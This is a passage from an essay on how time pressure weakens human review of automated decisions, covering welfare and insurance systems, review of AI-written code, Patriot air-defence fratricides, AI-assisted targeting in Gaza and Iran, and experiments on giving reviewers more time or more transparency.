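Counsellors in Poland's job centres changed very few of the program's profiles, possibly because they had little time. In the short-staffed office, sixty seven-minute interviews would take one counsellor a full seven-hour working day, which suggests that the number of people waiting determined the length of each interview. But counsellors also feared their supervisors, and the national figure for changed profiles can't separate the effect of that fear from the effect of time pressure. Comparing busy offices with quiet ones might separate the two. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis.

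Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, handled its large caseload mostly by removing human reviewers. A program took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what they had declared each fortnight. Before the scheme, officials checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. Under it, the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Staff who still handled cases had targets for completing them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

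Robodebt averaged people's income over the year, which creates a false debt for anyone who earned all their money in half of it. More time per case would not have fixed this, because an officer who spent an hour rechecking the arithmetic would have confirmed the same debt. The officer needed payslips and permission to drop the case.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes two jobs with even less time per decision. The first is border control. According to a 2014 source that Wagner quotes, the EU's border agency, Frontex, reports that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. This figure is for ordinary border checks, not reviews of an algorithm's output, but Wagner argues that guards are unlikely to have much longer when a program has flagged a passenger as a possible criminal. Based on conversations with people who know the work,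 Wagner also thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from the system, partly because police use the searches to test whether the system works. If officers have little choice but to follow these leads, giving them another minute would change little.

The second job is content moderation. Facebook's contract moderators in the 2010s typically had a few seconds for each post or picture, and workers in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. A moderator who reviews two thousand items in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. That may be plenty for a photograph that obviously breaks the rules but far too little for a joke that depends on local politics, so the average is a poor guide to whether moderators had enough time for the hard cases. They also had little training. Wagner calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", because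 a person is present but does little more than approve the machine's decision. Wagner gives no figures on how many of the system's mistakes moderators caught, so the effect of the pace is unmeasured.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, using internal company documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a program called PXDX compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and picked out combinations that were not on an approved list. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

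The average of 1.2 seconds is the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records at all. Even with the records, the caseload would have left too little time for a proper review. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Doing nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

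Cigna organised the work this way to save money. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that small claims had cost more to review than to pay, so Cigna had paid them. Former executives estimated that processing a refusal cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected this to produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved, so the policy made financial sense only if the doctors' review took almost no time.

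Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In an interview broadcast by OPB, the reporter Maya Miller discussed Cigna's further argument that automation gives medical directors time for more complex reviews. Miller agreed that the system automatically approves claims that match the list, but said the story was about the claims it refuses.

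Cigna's last argument, a case for delegation, would be a good one if nearly all of the refusals were correct. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, because most mistaken refusals would go unchallenged if, as Cigna expected, only 5% of patients appealed. A congressional letter quoted by ProPublica said that about 80% of one group of Cigna's refusals were overturned, but those were refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and the letter could only suggest that PXDX might have a similar record.

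Patients filed a class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (Associated Press, 2023). A judge later gave Cigna a partial win and let the plaintiffs amend their complaint a fourth time, according to Hilton in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case had not reached trial by late August 2026. In a joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), the two sides said they were still collecting evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

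### AI agents and the code they write

Programmers have long reviewed one another's proposed changes, called pull requests, before merging them into the shared code. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now write many of these pull requests. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large organisations were short of reviewers even before agents began proposing changes.

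The broadest figures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports the company's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger, which together imply about five times as much changed code. Review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. The review time probably includes waiting, because 91% more reading per pull request would have nearly quadrupled reviewers' total hours. Teams that adopt AI early may also differ from other teams in ways that affect these numbers.

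Reading speed limits how much code a person can review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats a guideline that nobody should review more than 200 lines an hour. An agent may write 800 lines in a few minutes, and a colleague following the guideline would need at least four hours to review them.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public projects, pull requests written by agents were more likely than those written by people to be merged without any recorded review, though the gap narrowed over time. In every month of the study, the typical merged pull request from an agent also took less time to merge. Reviewers may have approved the agents' work with little scrutiny, but it is equally possible that agents got simpler jobs. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include comments and approvals but not how carefully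 anyone read the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by how long they spent on each. Running the program to see whether it works ranked about one place higher for AI-written code than for human-written code, and writing feedback ranked almost one place lower. Thinking through the difficult logic stayed near the top for both. These are rankings from memory, so they show a change in priorities but not whether anyone spent more minutes on a review. They suggest that reviewers adapt to the machine's work instead of just doing the same check faster.

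Running code doesn't always reveal its defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Another hour won't necessarily help people who don't know what to test for. Time limits still affect how people use AI-written code. The freelance developers who had one hour pasted it in unchanged more often than those who had four.

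Small differences in accuracy between agents can also lead to much more review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two agents whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same overall reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's tasks and 29.6% of the second's. At 350 tasks a day, the first agent would need about 34 more reviews, which at eight minutes each would take more than half of one reviewer's day.

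Organisations have responded partly by limiting what reaches the reviewer. A team at the financial data company Bloomberg tried an agent called Pomona, which proposes small improvements to existing code. *Pomona* (2026) reports that the team started the agent by hand for each proposal and aimed for one a day. The agent produced 39 proposals over 55 working days, and the team merged or rejected all of them. The team later raised its limit on the size of a proposal to 100 lines, and a simple automatic check now rejects anything longer. At 200 lines an hour, each review takes at most half an hour. In terms of the constraint, the team fixed both *V* and *L* before asking how many reviewers it needed. As a result, an agent that could do far more work sits idle most of the day.

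Other organisations stop agents more often. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Frequent stops make each check smaller but increase the number of checks, so they help only if a person can judge ten steps much faster than a hundred. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way that groups of interacting agents can fail.

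### Telling time apart from authority, incentives and training

Considering what would happen if reviewers had twice as long and nothing else changed helps separate these causes. Patent examiners would probably search more and grant fewer patents, as the evidence from promotions and the 2010 change indicates. Cigna's doctors would still have had no file to read, and only 2.4 seconds for each claim.

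Reviewers without authority wouldn't gain much from extra time either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group looked at the method but couldn't change how the regulator applied it. The same publication notes that reviewers may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. Wagner's list of signs that a human check is only a formality covers training, legal liability, access to information and the power to change a decision, along with time.

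Incentives are hard to separate from time pressure because they often determine how long reviewers have. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the claims they had handled, and Muney said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. A review may be short because of what the organisation wants from its reviewers. If a regulator required longer reviews but left the incentive in place, the company might find another way to make them meaningless.

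Hurried reviewers also lean different ways in different cases. Patent examiners with fewer hours granted patents more often, while Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches. In both places, people gave the answer that took the least work. Frakes and Wasserman note that an examiner needs essentially no justification to grant a patent but has to write one to refuse it. A Polish counsellor had to type a reason to change a profile but not to keep it. An office that wants to predict what its reviewers will do in a hurry can therefore start by counting the steps each answer requires. It could also make both answers equally laborious, which would remove one reason for agreeing with the machine without giving reviewers more time.

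An office can test how time pressure affects its reviewers by comparing busy weeks with quiet ones, since the staff, rules and pay stay much the same. It can plant equally difficult errors in the queue in both kinds of week and compare how many the reviewers catch. Counting the proposals they overturn is not enough, because a busy week may also bring easier cases.

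## Time pressure in military targeting and air defence

An air defence crew under missile attack must decide before the missile arrives, and its commander can't extend that deadline. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, who write about human control of military AI, call the shortage of time "inherent" in settings such as nuclear early warning. Officers who plan strikes on buildings, bases or people usually choose when to attack and how many targets to hit in a day. Those choices determine how much time there is for each check, as a caseload does in an office, and a commander can slow the plan down to allow more time.

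### Missile crews with a minute or two to decide

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces used Patriot, a system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles, to defend against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another. Crews had to detect and engage the short-range FROG-7 within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

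In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which changes the operator from what Baum and Laux call a gate into a switch. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that crews facing ballistic missiles need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control directly.

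The MIT slides also compare how many people each mistake could kill. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures were 1,000 and ten, a crew would minimise expected deaths by firing whenever the chance that the object is a missile exceeds about 1%.

But missiles were rare. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio that the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put at about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a "missile" label justifies firing if the computer is at least 40 times as likely to give it to a missile as to an aircraft. If the computer only just met this standard, its "missile" labels would be wrong about 100 times for every time they were right. So a crew with no time to check can have good reason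 to fire on a label that is usually wrong. The only way to avoid killing friendly pilots is to make the label more accurate or find time to check it.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

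Simply waiting longer to fire would probably have saved the Tornado, even if the air defence crew had studied nothing further in that time. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the air defence crew.

The British board named eight contributory factors, most of which were in place long before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had not received one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included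 little on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew did not know about.

The American inquiry put more weight on the Tornado's equipment. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had acted within the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

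Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. As Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars*, they put the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

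US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. Its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), said that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

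The two accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. If Hawley is right, the pause that commanders had added was useless because the officer did not know, or did not remember, which order would end it. If Central Command is right, people did check again, but they compared reports that probably shared a cause and treated them as independent. A longer pause might not have corrected either mistake.

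After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get such approval before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

### What the reviews blamed besides time

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) were against these two aircraft. The other nine were against missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful. The board blamed the aircraft losses on poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems and a "largely automatic" way of operating. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor approach when many friendly aircraft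 were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the problem further back, to Patriot's training and culture. Tests had repeatedly shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. Patriot's culture instead emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An Army board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drills and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

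A general at the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the difficulty of staying alert through such boredom twenty years earlier. Hawley thinks it may be too much to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

The reviews do not isolate the effect of time pressure, since the same crews had the wrong training, missing codes and poor communications. They also cannot give an error detection rate, because investigators studied the two false labels that led to deaths, and their published findings do not count those that other crews noticed in time.

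### Experiments with strike planners and drone operators

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested whether people planning missile strikes rely more on automation when they are short of time. They recruited 18 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but lost two participants' data to software faults. Participants assigned Tomahawk missiles on various ships to missions, and each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high chance of hitting and took account of when each ship was due back in port. Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or press a button for a computer's plan, which always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best available.

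Each participant did the task twice, once in a relaxed version and once in a hurried one, with five minutes each time. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, and participants had to replan in the remaining 90 seconds.

As hypothesized, the hurried version roughly doubled the odds that people would use the computer's help more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans nor the sequences of steps people used to build them differed significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to harm the plans, or that the extra help from the computer made up for it.

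Participants may have used the computer more after the new orders because they had a second plan to make, not just because they had less time. The experiment also can't show overreliance, because the computer never proposed an invalid match. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer once the orders changed but had felt too pressed to think of it. The best plan made under time pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's answer as good enough and then improved a pair of assignments by hand.

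*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios were easy, with no civilians nearby or no enemies present. In the hard ones, an attack would probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might lead to allied deaths. Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and four seconds in the other half. They made decisions with and without advice from an AI, which they received after seeing the details but before deciding.

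Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2% of those that clearly did not and 60% of the hard ones. Salatino and colleagues report no significant effect of the time limit on these rates, but participants felt less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with four. The AI lowered it more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues interpret the drop under time pressure as support for the idea that hurry may lead to overreliance, but a 2.5-point change in how responsible people feel is poor evidence that they rely more on the AI.

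*Split-Second Decisions*, which appears to be a fuller account of the same research, reports that participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but that time pressure did not increase this effect. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest increase. The AI's suggestions were also sometimes obviously wrong, and such advice is the easiest kind to reject in four seconds. Salatino and colleagues cite one contrary result, from an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions. Those with 12 seconds per decision caught fewer of the automation's errors than those with 25.

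Soldiers may also distrust such systems more than critics expect. For *Black Box Warfare*, researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). They found strong evidence that the personnel avoided the algorithm's advice, especially when many civilians were at risk. The abstract mentions no time limit, so the result is hard to apply to an officer with a long list of targets and little time for each.

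### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into how Israel chose targets in its war in Gaza, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), Abraham reports that an AI system called Lavender marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Early in the war, he writes, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence, despite knowing that the system made mistakes in about 10% of cases. One source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

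The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, which drew on the same testimony, quotes a Lavender user who spent 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day". The user felt like no more than a stamp of approval.

Judging by those numbers, it seems the caseload did not force such a short check. Checking 48 targets for 20 seconds each takes 16 minutes, and even ten minutes each would take only eight hours. Unless the officer had a great deal of other work, the army could have required much longer checks without adding staff. At the reported error rate, about five of the 48 people would have been marked by mistake, and checking whether the target is male can catch only the mistakes where the system had marked a woman.

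The IDF, Israel's military, denied the central claims in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the statement, IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

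The statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be partly true, but they conflict directly on what Lavender is. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure therefore rests on the testimony of unnamed officers and is not a measured average for the army.

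### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons.

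That morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The strike killed at least 123 children, and the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

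According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which draws on American reporting, US intelligence had listed the school's site as military years before the strike. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

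If both statements are accurate, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, although nobody had agreed to provide warnings. That would be an error of omission, which automation bias can produce. The sources behind Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old images with new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

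The Pentagon has not publicly answered the question. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report described in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) found that the government had not formally released any findings or directly accepted blame. The findings were still unpublished in late November. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

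None of these accounts gives the time anyone spent checking the school or any other target. The pace of the strikes, 1,000 targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can review targets at once and can start before the war begins. If 100 people had checked 1,000 targets in a single eight-hour shift, each target would have had 48 minutes of review. If they had worked the same shift every day for the previous three weeks, each target would have had nearly 17 hours.

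Some signs suggest that the reviewers had too much to do. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes reports that officials added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, on top of those collected over several years. Semafor says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. But faster planning does not by itself shorten the check of whether the target is right, and neither account reports what happened to that check.

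### How much of the hurry is necessary

The military case for speed is strongest when waiting is dangerous. If a Patriot crew waited until it was certain about an incoming missile, the missile would kill them first. Attack planners can make a similar argument for quickly striking leaders, aircraft and mobile missile launchers, because the enemy will move or hide them after the first explosion. A slower campaign also gives the enemy more time to strike back, which can lead to more deaths on the attacker's side.

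Most of that argument does not apply to a building. The Minab site had been on file for years and would still have been there the next day. The planners could have left it off the first day's list without giving up surprise against the other targets. Even if it had been an active base, the benefit of striking it on the first morning instead of a day later would have had to justify not checking a recent photograph.

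Commanders seem to have used much of the time that AI saves for more strikes, though it could also go into checking. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that AI let US forces carry out more than twice as many strikes per day with significantly fewer analysts. If "fewer" meant half as many, each strike would have had at most a quarter of the analysts' time it used to get. Sankar was describing an achievement, and it is one if the analysts' work was mostly clerical. But if they also caught errors, such as a target listed as a base that had become a school, having less time for each strike could lead them to miss more of those errors.

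Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He argued that the targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes win a war. After nine months and many thousands of strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This weakens the claim that the pace was necessary, though it does not prove that a slower campaign would have done better.

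Hoping for both speed and accuracy, some targeting experts suggest that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. This check would add little time per target, but it would help only if the people who received the anomalies could delay a strike.

Even in air defence, some of the time pressure is avoidable. There was time to write Patriot's classification criteria carefully, and the Army could have taught crews about false alarms months before the war. When the enemy sets the deadline, careful human judgement has to come earlier, in decisions about what the system may fire at and when it may run in automatic mode.

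### What US policy and treaty talks require

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much time that judgement needs. The 2023 version does not require an extra review by senior officials for certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against time-critical attacks. The exemption therefore covers systems that leave their operators the least time, presumably because a slower defence would fail.

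Hawley describes an older requirement with the same weakness. For about 20 years, US air defence systems had to be under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In practice, officials would say a system met the requirement even if it had little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they agreed on principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A draft text from 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and proposes limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate. These limits do not guarantee the operator any minimum time to decide.

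These rules also deal mainly with autonomous weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets for people to approve. Amoroso and colleagues argue that such decision aids raise equally urgent problems, because time pressure, the limits of human attention and opaque software can leave the person who formally has authority over the use of force with little real influence. They propose extending meaningful human control, a concept that campaigners and diplomats developed for autonomous weapons, to these aids.

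A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available, so the law can require more checking from staff who have had a building on file for years than from a crew facing a missile a minute away. The wording does not settle how far commanders who set the pace themselves can cite a lack of time to justify a shorter check.

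## Whether more time or a different design restores checking

An organisation that sets its own pace can give reviewers more time or redesign the review. Either change restores checking only if it raises the error detection rate, regardless of its effect on overall accuracy.

### More seconds per case

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, based on ten facts about each student, such as absences and weekly study hours. Participants practised on 15 students and were told that an AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction shown. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. For eight of the 36, the researchers had changed a correct AI prediction to the wrong one.

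People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1.5 to 27 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit, although a quarter of those predictions were also wrong, according to the published figures. Extra time therefore seems to have helped people reject the reversed predictions but not the AI's own errors.

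### Spending the time where the AI is least sure

Few offices can give every case more time, so Rastogi and colleagues propose giving the shortest time allowed to cases where the AI reports high confidence and giving all the time saved to the rest. They prove that this is the best split between the two groups if more time improves decisions when the AI's confidence is low but not when it is high. The second condition can hold because people who think longer about a good prediction may end up rejecting it.

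Suppose reviewers have 3,500 seconds for 200 files, or 17.5 seconds each. The AI makes 50 errors and reports low confidence on 100 files. As in the experiment, reviewers catch 48% of errors with ten seconds per file and 67% with 25. With 17.5 seconds, they catch about 57.5%. The new rule gives 25 seconds to each low-confidence file and ten to each of the others, which takes the same total time.

| Where the 50 errors are | Caught with equal time | Caught with time set by confidence |
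|---|---|---|
| 40 in low-confidence files, 10 in the rest | 29 | 32 |
| 25 in each | 29 | 29 |
| 10 in low-confidence files, 40 in the rest | 29 | 26 |

The gain is three errors when the AI's confidence is a good guide, and the loss is three when it is equally misleading.

Rastogi and colleagues then tried the rule on 479 people. This time the AI lacked three of the facts that participants could see, so people had a real chance of correcting it.

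| Group | Overall accuracy | Right when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Changing the time alone raised the error detection rate by about one point. It rose by another six when people could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. No group saw the confidence label while having equal time for every case, so the label may account for most of the improvement. People with no AI and the same 25 seconds did far better on the cases the AI got wrong than any group that saw its answer. They evidently knew enough to get most of those cases right, and the extra seconds did not undo the influence of a wrong prediction.

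Telling people to slow down has not helped much either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people whose trust in an aid did not match its performance got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Their accuracy did not improve. The best evidence that more time helps still comes from the US patent examiners, who had to search for evidence themselves and had no proposed answer to accept.

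### Showing the aid's reasoning

If reviewers could see how an aid reached its answer, they might find a mistake without redoing the work. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether this makes up for a short deadline. In their experiment on assigning uninhabited vehicles, a 12-second limit lowered the share of errors caught and raised participants' reported workload. A display that revealed more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy but did not reduce the deadline's harm.

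*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the fuller display did not change workload in that experiment, and that accuracy rose mostly because participants accepted correct advice more often. The experimenters set the decision times, so the results can't show whether the display saved time.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reports a new experiment with 131 students on a similar task. The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot it, and conditions such as rain could change all three. The fuller display had bar charts of the aid's calculation, with a symbol for each condition the aid had included. If the aid had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing, and a student could see that by comparing the chart with the map. The aid was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

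With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pooled six experiments of this kind and found the same pattern and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid. In one experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, acceptance of correct advice rose from 88% to 94%.

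People may treat a visible explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check an automated aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less and were no more accurate.

Half of the 131 students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident (defined in training as 90% and 60%). When the label was "somewhat", they rejected more of the aid's advice, both wrong and right, and took longer. Over all missions, the labels made no difference to accuracy or to the share of errors caught. The confidence label in Rastogi's experiment is therefore less likely to help everywhere.

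*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The Los Angeles court assistant's links to the case file probably met that condition. For a benefits clerk, a link to the two statements for the same savings account would also meet it. A paragraph explaining why the applicant's savings exceed the limit would not, because the clerk would still have to find the statements.

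### Asking for the person's view first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can take the easy answer. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples. In the usual version for AI advice, reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's.

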